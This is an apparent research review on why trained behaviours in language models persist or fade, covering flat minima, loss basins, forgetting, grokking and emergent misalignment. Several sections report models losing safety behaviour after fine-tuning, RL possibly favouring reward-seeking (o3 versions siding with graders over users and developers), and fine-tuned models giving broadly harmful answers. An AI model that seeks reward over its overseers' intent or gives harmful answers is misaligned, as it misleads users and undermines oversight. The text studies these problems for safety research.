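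SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, so Watts and colleagues used it only near the end of training in a larger test. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual method. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, by 22% after another, and by 35% after training on general instructions. It also cut the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%. It did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on texts about music, and they don't know why.

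*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) reports a similar association after a change in architecture. Its transformers carry a running average of earlier layers' updates from one layer to the next. They reached flatter minima and forgot less than ordinary transformers.

Before fine-tuning, the two versions of OLMo-2-1B had average benchmark scores of 43.2 with the usual method and 42.9 with SAM. These scores are incomplete evidence that SAM made the model more robust without changing the simplicity of what it computes, which would fit the view that simplicity and robustness are separate properties. Watts and colleagues don't make this inference. Two models can have the same average score while answering many individual questions differently, and nobody measured the complexity of either model's function.

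Training for noise tolerance may also make the learned function simpler, as the two-matrix network illustrates. Adding noise to that network's weights during training penalizes each feature in proportion to its strength. With the numbers used earlier, the best strength for every feature drops by 0.25, and features weaker than 0.25 disappear. SAM isn't the same as adding random noise, but a similar effect could explain why SAM models often had a slightly higher pretraining loss. Researchers could test this by comparing the two OLMo models on a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on their weights.

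### Basins with steep sides

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They moved the weights in random directions and recorded the share of test questions the models still got right. The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed. The researchers call the region of stable scores a basin. It was hard to see in a model with half a billion parameters and was wider and clearer in larger models.

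Different abilities of the same model had basins of different sizes. In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for safe behaviour was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, while the one for coding was narrower. In a Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. So we can't call a trained model robust in general, because the same change to its weights may ruin one ability but not another.

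Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction from the same starting point. In every model they tested, every ability collapsed after a very short move in that direction. Fine-tuning fell between random directions and the worst one. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on data similar to the original moved the weights in a direction that looked much like a random one. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset from a different source, moved them in a direction where the basin was narrower. Training on harmful examples quickly removed the model's safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact.

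Fine-tuning can make a model much less safe even when nobody designed the data to do so. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the rate of harmful responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.

They also prove a guarantee that holds whichever direction fine-tuning moves the weights. It applies to a model whose weights get fresh Gaussian noise each time someone uses it, so its score is an average over nearby weight settings. If fine-tuning moves the weights by much less than the noise's standard deviation σ, the distributions of noisy weights before and after fine-tuning overlap almost completely, so the average score can't change much. A model that scores 0.9 with the noise will stay above 0.5 as long as fine-tuning moves its weights by less than about 1.28σ.

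This distance is tiny in a large model. Suppose σ is 0.003 and the model has 7 billion weights. The model tolerates noise that typically moves the weights a total distance of about 250, but the guarantee covers fine-tuning only up to a distance of about 0.004. The first distance is some 65,000 times the second. As far as anyone can prove, a wide basin therefore gives almost no protection against moves in the worst direction.

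In practice, noise tolerance was more useful than the theorem suggests. Chen and colleagues pretrained a model with 127 million parameters while adding random noise to its weights, which made its basin wider. The model forgot less after fine-tuning on Alpaca than models trained with SAM or the usual method. They argue that random noise should do more damage than benign fine-tuning, which is meant to improve the model. That argument is weak, because their own results for Qwen show that an Alpaca step can do more damage than a random step of the same length.

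Chen and colleagues also found that basins widen over the course of pretraining, whereas Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to noise. The choice of measure might explain the difference. Suppose noise lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The model still gets the question right, but its loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51. If longer training makes a model more confident, its answers could become harder to flip even as its loss becomes more sensitive to noise. Chen and colleagues do report that basins appear in scores based on right and wrong answers, but not in measures based on probabilities.

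For a trait like honesty, both measures matter. A developer may care mainly about whether the model gives the honest answer, but if the probability of that answer drops from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that samples its answers according to their probabilities will give the wrong one four times as often.

### Accurate nearby, wrong over a whole run

Researchers could avoid relying on averages by measuring how a particular ability responds to particular changes in the weights. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tried this for individual facts. For each fact, Su and Zhang tracked the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. If this gap falls below zero, the model has forgotten the fact. They changed the weights slightly in eight directions, measured how each gap changed, and used the results to predict the effect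 of other small changes.

The predictions were accurate, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but only when the directions came from the gradients of the facts themselves. Random directions changed the gaps by less than the computation's rounding errors, so a small random change again had far less effect than a well-aimed one.

But when Su and Zhang used the same measurements to predict which facts a model would forget over a full fine-tuning run, all five of their preregistered predictions failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check their method. They also prove that local measurements alone cannot determine what happens further away, since two systems can match exactly near the starting point and behave differently beyond it.

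Su and Zhang could still use the measurements to identify some facts that would survive. They estimated how much each fact's response to weight changes could shift during a run, and compared this with how far the fact was from being forgotten. When the possible shift was smaller than that distance, the fact survived in every one of almost 45,000 combinations of a fact and a test run. This covered about 31% of the facts they considered. Most of the other facts survived too, so the method is better at finding safe facts than at predicting which ones the model will lose. The tests used short runs of 40 or 80 steps and trained only a small set of added weights.

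Other evidence suggests that tolerance of rounding does not always predict survival under fine-tuning. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models and measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns each model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens. Effective rank is low when a few directions account for most of the matrix. Rounding usually did the most damage to the models with the lowest effective rank. But forgetting after fine-tuning was largely unrelated to effective rank, and some of the models with the lowest rank performed best on the original text afterwards.

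Effective rank describes the shape of one matrix, not the curvature of the loss, so this doesn't contradict Watts and colleagues. It does mean developers can't assume that a measure that predicts damage from rounding will also predict forgetting.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

So far, forgetting has meant a decline in a model's outputs, but a model can retain the information behind a behaviour after it stops showing that behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated the loss of behaviour from the loss of information using an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways. They pretrained a transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half the expansions.

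The model soon stopped writing the missing expansions, but internally it still treated them as equivalent to the ones that remained and could use them as context to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after fine-tuning that lasted orders of magnitude longer.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how small steps add up. They trained with Adam, which makes each weight's step roughly as large as the learning rate. The distance a weight moves grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point the same way, but only with the square root of that number if their signs vary at random. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight needs about 100 steps to move 0.01 in a consistent direction, but about 10,000 to drift that far at random. At 0.00001, it needs about 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps.

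The experiments matched this prediction. Across learning rates, the time needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to remove the internal representation was inversely proportional to its square. The researchers also changed the loss so that expansions stopped affecting training once they were rare enough. The representation still faded slowly as before, so continued pressure against those expansions wasn't the cause.

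They saw something similar in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. In fewer than 100 steps, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only later. If the researchers brought French back before then, the model recovered it immediately. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger model for writing code, they found the same delay only in limited cases.

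These results suggest that a model that tolerates weight noise should keep its representations for longer during the slow loss, because that loss comes from nearly random changes that accumulate. Tolerance of random noise gives little reason to expect protection from the fast suppression, which comes from a consistent push against the behaviour. Luo and colleagues didn't measure noise tolerance, so their results don't test this prediction. Training noise is also stronger in some directions than others, so tolerance of Gaussian noise would be only an approximate guide.

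The loss of honesty described in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, which the researchers reversed by restoring a small set of neurons, looks like the early stage of this process, so a developer who sees honesty disappear after a short run may still be able to recover it. Likewise, if a developer trains a model to stop some unwanted behaviour, the representations behind that behaviour may remain in the weights.

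### Training on the old behaviour too

Luo and colleagues could delay or prevent the slow loss by pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values, but this left the fast suppression unchanged. A developer can protect the behaviour directly by including it in the new training. Marek and colleagues did this with replay, in which a model continues to train on examples of its earlier behaviour. They had the model generate these examples, then penalized any change in its predictions on them while it learned the new task.

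Replay nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge, but with replay the scores hardly fell. Replay also prevented the forgetting that high learning rates usually cause. Across models of various sizes, it reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

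Changing the training data gradually also helps. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch from pretraining to instruction data with a gradual transition between the two losses. In OLMo-1B, the gradual transition reduced the damage associated with long pretraining, and so did mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text. How much of its pretraining a model retains therefore depends partly on how developers fine-tune it.

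*RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by the KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers reached the same performance as supervised training with a smaller change, and forgot less. The KL divergence compares functions rather than weights, so rescaling a network's layers as Dinh and colleagues did would not affect it. But developers can compute it only once fine-tuning has begun, so they can use it to help choose between training methods but not to predict how robust a model will be.

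## When continued training replaces a simple solution with a complex one

A network can lose a behaviour even if its training data never change, because a more complex solution may fit the same task slightly better. Training will move the network away from the simple solution if the loss is lower elsewhere, even when the simple solution tolerates weight noise as well as before.

### Better fit against lower complexity

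For a Bayesian learner, the free energy nL + λ log n determines when this should happen. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 50 and a complex one has λ = 200, but the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01. After n examples, the higher loss has raised the simple solution's free energy by 0.01n relative to the complex one's, while the lower λ has reduced it by 150 log n. The reduction is larger at first, but it grows only logarithmically, so the 0.01n increase eventually exceeds it.

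| Examples | Cost of worse fit | Saving from lower λ | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,382 | simple, by a factor of 10^557 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,727 | simple, by a factor of 10^316 |
| 181,600 | 1,816 | 1,816 | about equal |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 1,892 | complex, by a factor of 10^481 |

The switch is abrupt. Only 1,000 examples past the crossover, the complex solution is about 10,000 times as probable as the simple one. If the difference in loss were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the simple solution would remain more probable until about 2.2 million examples.

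Neither solution changes as the data accumulate. A developer who measured the simple solution's noise tolerance at 100,000 examples and again at 300,000 would get the same result, even though training would have replaced that solution with the complex one in between.

The calculation ignores the smaller terms in the free energy. If they favoured the complex solution by 100, for example, the switch would happen about 11,000 examples earlier. Ordinary training also isn't Bayesian and can use the same example many times, so for real networks the formula is at best a guide to which solution comes first.

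### Learning a method, then a list

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of switch in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence has 16 input-output pairs. Each input is eight random numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, together called a "task", stay the same throughout a sequence. The network never sees them, so it has to work them out from the earlier pairs to predict the next output. The tasks come from a fixed list, and the researchers varied its length from one task to 32,768. They also trained a network that got a new task for every sequence.

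A network can do this in two ways. In the specialized method, it memorizes the list, checks how well each task on it explains the pairs so far, and gives more weight to the tasks that fit. The general method is ridge regression, which fits the eight weights to the pairs by least squares while pulling them towards zero. The general method works just as well on tasks that aren't on the list.

For any finite list, the specialized method has the lowest possible average error on the training distribution. If there is only one task, the method has the correct weights from the start, so its squared error is 0.125, the variance of the noise, from the first prediction. Ridge regression predicts zero for the first output, which gives a squared error of about 8 for a typical task. With a longer list, the specialized method also has to identify the task, so its advantage shrinks.

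Carroll and colleagues tracked the networks' error on new tasks, which falls as a network approaches the general method and rises again if it specializes. The outcome depended on the length of the list.

| Tasks on the list | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Straight to the specialized method |
| 6 or 8 | Partway towards the general method, then specialized |
| 16 to 128 | Close to the general method, then specialized |
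| 182 or 256 | Close to the general method, then partway back |
| 362 or more | To the general method, with no switch |

With 16 to 128 tasks, a network learned a method that works on any task of this kind and later lost it, even though its training data still came from the same source.

The researchers also used 512 sequences from a task on every list to compare the networks' predictions throughout training. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The second strongest direction tracked the difference between the two methods, although the analysis included no information about either method. As list length increased towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards the general method before turning back.

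Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. As the list grew, they found that the difference in loss between the two methods shrank. The estimated LLC of the specialized networks rose, exceeding that of the general method at about the list length where the temporary general solution began to appear. With very few tasks, the specialized method is both simpler and more accurate, so neither loss nor complexity favors moving toward the general one. With a medium list, the specialized method is more accurate but more complex, as in the calculation above. With a long list, the difference in loss is so small that the network would switch only after training had ended.

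The general method isn't always simpler than memorization. Memorizing four tasks takes only 32 numbers, and a network may need less precision to store those than to carry out a regression. Memorizing 128 tasks takes 1,024 numbers.

The LLC measurements only partly support this explanation. The specialized networks' LLC stopped rising at around 32 tasks. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that these networks had learned the specialized method incompletely. Growing complexity therefore can't explain why the outcome kept changing between 32 and 362 tasks. The shrinking difference in loss might explain it, since a difference ten times smaller delayed the switch about twelvefold in the earlier calculation. The researchers also measured the general method's LLC in networks trained on long lists, which may differ from networks that used that method only temporarily.

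The theory also predicts that networks should always switch from the general method to the specialized one eventually, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons without settling on one, including limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

Some explanations of similar switches don't involve complexity. Transformers that learn to classify items from examples in the prompt can later come to rely on labels memorized in their weights. Carroll and colleagues describe one model of this in which the network learns to use the prompt faster than it memorizes, and another in which using the prompt is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples of them.

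### Grokking and its reversal

Grokking, the delayed generalization that Fan and colleagues saw in their arithmetic task, goes in the opposite direction, from memorization to a general rule. In a common example, a network learns to add numbers that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 50 = 37.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between circuits, the mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into answers. A network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Once it gets every training problem right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors smaller ones. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights, so training can reduce the combined loss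 and penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first and generalize later.

A simple simulation with two lookup tables, one for each kind of circuit, behaved this way. When the researchers made the generalizing table less efficient, it never took over. When they let the network learn both tables equally fast, it generalized without delay.

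Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A rule for addition already covers any problem we add to the training set, while a memorizing circuit has to store each new answer. Suppose that, to reach a given level of confidence, the rule needs weights whose squares add up to 400, and memorizing needs 0.4 per problem. Memorizing is then more efficient below 1,000 problems, and the rule is more efficient above that.

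To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on enough correct answers that they relied almost entirely on the rule. With more training problems, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while the others didn't. Efficiency varied a lot between runs, though, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

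The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of the same data, even though every remaining example fits the rule. Varma and colleagues observed this and call it "ungrokking". They trained networks on all the problems until accuracy reached 100%, then continued on subsets of different sizes. Below a critical size, accuracy on the problems they had left out fell sharply to nearly zero. The critical size didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more heavily. They found similar transitions on many other tasks.

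They also trained new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible problems, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy, such as 83%. In those runs, the two circuits seem to have been about equally efficient. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

Ungrokking is a form of forgetting that needs no new examples, let alone ones that contradict the old behaviour. Fine-tuning an honest model on a narrow set of entirely honest answers might therefore still weaken its honesty, if some narrower behaviour fits those answers more efficiently. Mixing in earlier examples, known as replay, should help by keeping the data varied enough for the general behaviour to remain the more efficient one.

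It's hard to say how likely this is in practice. Most fine-tuning runs are short, whereas Varma and colleagues trained small networks until their accuracy settled. They also warn that their explanation depends on a clear gap between memorizing circuits and general ones, while a language model relies on many kinds of circuit that learn at different speeds.

Weight decay, as well as data, may influence which solution lasts. Varma and colleagues cite a finding that transformers that had learned to use examples in the prompt later lost this ability when trained without weight decay, but kept it when trained with weight decay. They suspect circuit efficiency explains this too, since using the prompt is a general method.

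### Grokking without weight decay

The biggest gap in the explanation is that networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also tends to favour generalizing circuits, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency.

A more efficient solution also isn't necessarily more tolerant of noise. The two properties coincide in the two-weight network, where the steepest curvature is exactly twice the quantity that weight decay penalizes, so among settings that double the input, the one with the smallest weights is also the flattest. But Fan and colleagues found that the region around a network's weights shrank as the network grokked.

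*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain grokking without relying on weight decay. It compares solutions with similar training loss by their LLCs (λ) instead of the size of their weights. The free energies of these solutions differ mainly by the difference in λ times log n, where n is the number of examples, so the solution with the lower λ should be favored once n is large enough. The paper also derives exact formulas for the LLC in some shallow networks.

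But if the losses are equal, the λ log n term favours the simpler solution for any amount of data. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a switch towards lower complexity then has to come from the smaller terms in the free energy. Suppose the general rule has λ = 50, memorizing has λ = 200, and the smaller terms favour memorizing by 1,000. The rule is then more probable only above about 790 examples. With fewer, memorizing would become more probable again, much as in ungrokking.

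Grokking also happens while the dataset stays the same size. The free energy can at most predict which solution the network should end up with for a given dataset size n, so something else, such as the slow learning of the general rule, has to explain why the network takes so long to reach it. In addition, the formula applies to minima of the expected loss over all possible data, and a network that has memorized a third of the addition problems probably isn't at one. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) treats it as an open question how far the free energy can predict when a network will grok.

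### Varied reinforcement learning

In the regression experiments, a longer list of tasks made the general method persist. A similar effect may occur in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score highly more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during this training.

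An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training could favour one such trait, reward-seeking, in which a language model works out what the grader will reward and then does that. In each attempt, the language model either seeks reward or uses a skill specific to the environment (a task with its own grader). With only one environment, reward-seeking takes over if it scores higher at the start or if the model gets better at it quickly enough. With many environments, practice in one can help in the others. If a tenth of the benefit carries over to each of the other environments, reward-seeking is reinforced 10.9 times as strongly with 100 environments as with one, while a skill that doesn't carry over gets no extra reinforcement. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over.

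This depends on reward-seeking earning higher scores on average and carrying over at least as well as the specific skills do. The post describes several of the model's other assumptions as strong and unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well between environments without being reward-seeking.

Honesty might also generalise well if every grader rewards it. But if some graders give high scores to confident falsehoods, reward-seeking will do well in all the environments and honesty in only some. Adding more varied environments could then make training favour honesty less, even though honesty is simple and general.

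A trait can also spread without helping the model score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes a trait's average according to how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are polite and score 0.9 on average, while the rest score 0.6. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its score, the polite share rises to 50%, even if politeness had no influence on the scores. In a small simulation, a trait that didn't affect reward became more common when it correlated with better actions and less common when it correlated with worse ones. Its frequency couldn't change if no action showed the trait at the start.

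The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in a similar test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. Both studies compared models with more and less training, so they don't show whether more varied training would make a difference.

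## Whether broad dispositions in language models are more robust than narrow ones

A broad disposition is a tendency to act a certain way across many situations, such as answering honestly on any subject. A narrow behaviour applies to only one kind of input, such as answering honestly about medicine. The narrow behaviour takes slightly more words to describe because it needs a condition. If behaviours with shorter descriptions are more robust, the broad disposition should be more robust than the narrow behaviour. Researchers can test this by training each into a separate copy of the same model. The closest comparison so far used bad behaviour rather than honesty.

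### From bad medical advice to general misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It also happens after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

In work from July 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied why models learn a broad behaviour when a narrow one would also fit the training data. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, about 60% of the model's answers to medical questions gave bad advice, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

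Training the model to give bad advice only about medicine was difficult. The researchers tried adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. The broad misalignment disappeared only when they reduced the bad advice to about a twelfth of the examples. At that point the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow behaviour either.

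The researchers confined the bad advice to medicine by penalizing changes in the model's predictions on other subjects. They wrote non-medical questions, with both good and bad answers, and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions on this text moved from those of the original chat model. They then trained the model to fit the bad medical advice while keeping this divergence low. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned replies to the general questions.

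A weaker penalty could produce models that only looked narrow. They gave no misaligned replies at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added. The broad behaviour was already present, but too weak to show in their replies. Models trained with a stronger penalty didn't change in this way, so the researchers used them for their comparisons.

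### Comparing the two solutions

Turner, Soligo and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small addition to the middle of its 48 layers. They used three kinds of addition and produced one broad and one narrow solution with each. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million, and a rank-32 adapter has 320,000.

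They first scaled each addition up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions usually had to be larger than the broad ones to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher. The broad solution was more efficient, in the sense Varma and colleagues used for grokking.

They then added noise according to the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

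where x is the trained vector or matrix and y is a random one at right angles to it. If y is as long as x, the noise rotates x without changing its length. The rotation is about 6 degrees when ε is 0.1 and 30 degrees when ε is 0.5. At every noise level, and for all three kinds of addition, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

Finally, they continued training the narrow solutions on the bad medical advice without the penalty. The steering vector and the adapters all went back to the broad solution, and the models became generally misaligned.

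This is good evidence that the broad solution is easier to learn and keep when the training data are all bad medical advice. It's much weaker evidence that simplicity makes a behaviour robust, because nobody measured the simplicity of either solution separately from its weights. Defining simplicity by the size or noise tolerance of the weights would make the argument circular. The broad rule is shorter in English, but it moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original chat model's as the narrow rule did, even on medical questions.

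The noise test also partly repeats the comparison of sizes, because the formula scales the noise to the length of x. Suppose the broad addition has length 1 and the narrow one has length 1.5. With ε at 0.2, the noise moves them by about 0.2 and 0.3. If the loss has the same curvature around both, it rises 2.25 times as much for the narrow one, only because it is longer. Adding noise of the same absolute size to both would separate the effect of length from that of curvature.

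The researchers also scored noise tolerance by the loss on bad medical advice, not by the model's behavior on other subjects, so their result shows only that bad medical advice withstands noise better when it is part of a broad tendency. The tendency itself could still be fragile, because a model with added noise might keep giving bad medical advice but go back to answering other questions normally. And since the noise affected only the small additions, the test doesn't show what would happen after rounding all of a model's billions of weights.

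The broad solution had a lower training loss, which could explain why the model returned to it even if the narrow solution wasn't fragile. When the researchers instead added the penalty to a broadly misaligned model, it eventually became narrow, so each solution lasted only under training that favoured it.

### The cost of a condition

The broad solution had a lower loss on medical questions, which is odd because both solutions are supposed to give bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution needs something like an "if medical" gate, which sometimes fails to detect a medical question. The model would then favor a good answer and assign a very low probability to the bad one in the training data. The loss for a low probability is so high that a few such failures can outweigh many small advantages.

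For example, suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives it a probability of 0.7 on 95% of questions, but only 0.001 on the 5% where the gate misfires. The narrow model does better on 95% of questions, but its average loss is higher, at 0.68. To match the broad model, its gate could misfire on no more than about 2.4% of questions.

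This was a guess, and others who discussed the work doubted it. Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a gate that treated every doubtful case as medical would avoid the heavily penalized errors. The model would then give bad advice on a few borderline subjects, a much milder failure than praising dictators. Alternatively, training may find a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a conditional one. That would explain a difference in speed, but it would explain the comparisons only if the narrow solution also stayed worse after long training.

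Another suggestion was that a change of personality shifts the outputs in the same way for every input, while a conditional policy has to learn how the output should depend on the input. A steering vector, for example, adds the same numbers to the activations whatever the prompt, so it can't by itself limit the change to medical prompts. A narrow steering vector works only if later layers respond to those numbers differently when the subject is medicine. Training with the penalty found such vectors, but they plausibly have to be longer than broad ones and point in a more exact direction.

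The way the researchers made the data may also have made the broad solution easier to learn. They had another language model write the bad advice from a short instruction to be subtly misaligned within a narrow subject. A model trained on the results may find it easier to learn something like that instruction than to learn when it applies. If so, bad advice written by many people for different reasons might generalize less.

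Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used human-written answers in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained one model on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public website and another on the most upvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, though the one trained on downvoted answers was more so. A machine-written instruction therefore can't be the whole explanation. Since good chemistry answers contain no bad behaviour to generalize from, some of the misalignment probably comes from forgetting earlier safety training.

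They also tested whether ordinary training could find a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to try to move the model into a different minimum. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The largest advantage was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as we'd expect if it were mostly chance.

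This fits the view that the broad solution is hard to avoid. But the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, in which case they provide little evidence about other minima. The narrow solutions that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found had a higher loss, so this search would not have counted them anyway.

### How broad the misbehaviour is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful the further a question was from the fine-tuning data. If the model had simply learned to be harmful, it should have been about equally harmful on every subject. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and recorded the activations each one produced in the model before fine-tuning. They measured the distance between these activations and the average for the fine-tuning prompts, then fine-tuned the model and scored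 its answers for harmfulness.

The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 means that harmfulness always falls as distance grows. For the original models it was −0.07. The relationship for single questions is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the layer with the strongest correlation. Their automated scores also correlated with human scores at only about 0.6.

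The format of the data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as ordinary advice, keeping the content the same, and made a similar change to a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell by 52.5% on average. For the insecure code, this is surprising if all that matters is how close the training data is to the questions, since advice should be closer than code to ordinary questions.

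Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice share a direction in their activations that controls misalignment. Li and colleagues found one shared by models trained on medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. Misalignment therefore involves more than one direction in these models.

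They also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. Distance from the training data predicted harmfulness in the fine-tuned models but, on average, not in the instructed ones, so Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil persona. But the results varied widely between models. In the Olmo model, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.66 with an evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this test did not distinguish the two.

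All this weakens the argument from short descriptions. "Give harmful answers" is brief, but the model learned a function whose harmfulness varies by subject, which would take much longer to describe. Adding a random token or two to the end of a question could also change how harmful the answer was by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. A behaviour that depends this much on the prompt is only partly a stable disposition. But Li and colleagues didn't train narrow solutions, so the broad solution could still be more efficient.

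In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how long the misbehaviour lasts when the training data change. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky ones again. At regular intervals, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Misalignment jumped during the first stage but almost vanished after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

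This is weaker evidence than it first seemed that good behaviour, once restored, is hard to undo, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again after realignment. Answer length explained much of the apparent speed and permanence of the recovery, but it did not explain the original misalignment, which they reproduced.

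They regard emergent misalignment as real but brittle. They also found that it hardly affected the model's responses to openly harmful requests, which is another limit on its breadth. Their experiments didn't include a narrow solution, so they can't show whether broad misalignment is more or less brittle than narrow misalignment. The experiments do show that an advantage under continued training on bad advice doesn't necessarily carry over to training on good advice.

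### Alignment as the smaller dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that how fragile good behaviour is depends on how much data the model was trained on to produce it. They start from the point that better predictions allow a shorter code, so training a language model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress that text.

A model of limited size can't learn every pattern in its training data, and most of the possible compression comes from the largest dataset. Suppose one pattern saves 0.01 bits per token on a trillion tokens of pretraining text, and another saves one bit per token on 10 million tokens of alignment data. The first saves 10 billion bits in total and the second saves 10 million. If the model has room for only one, it compresses the combined data better by keeping the first.

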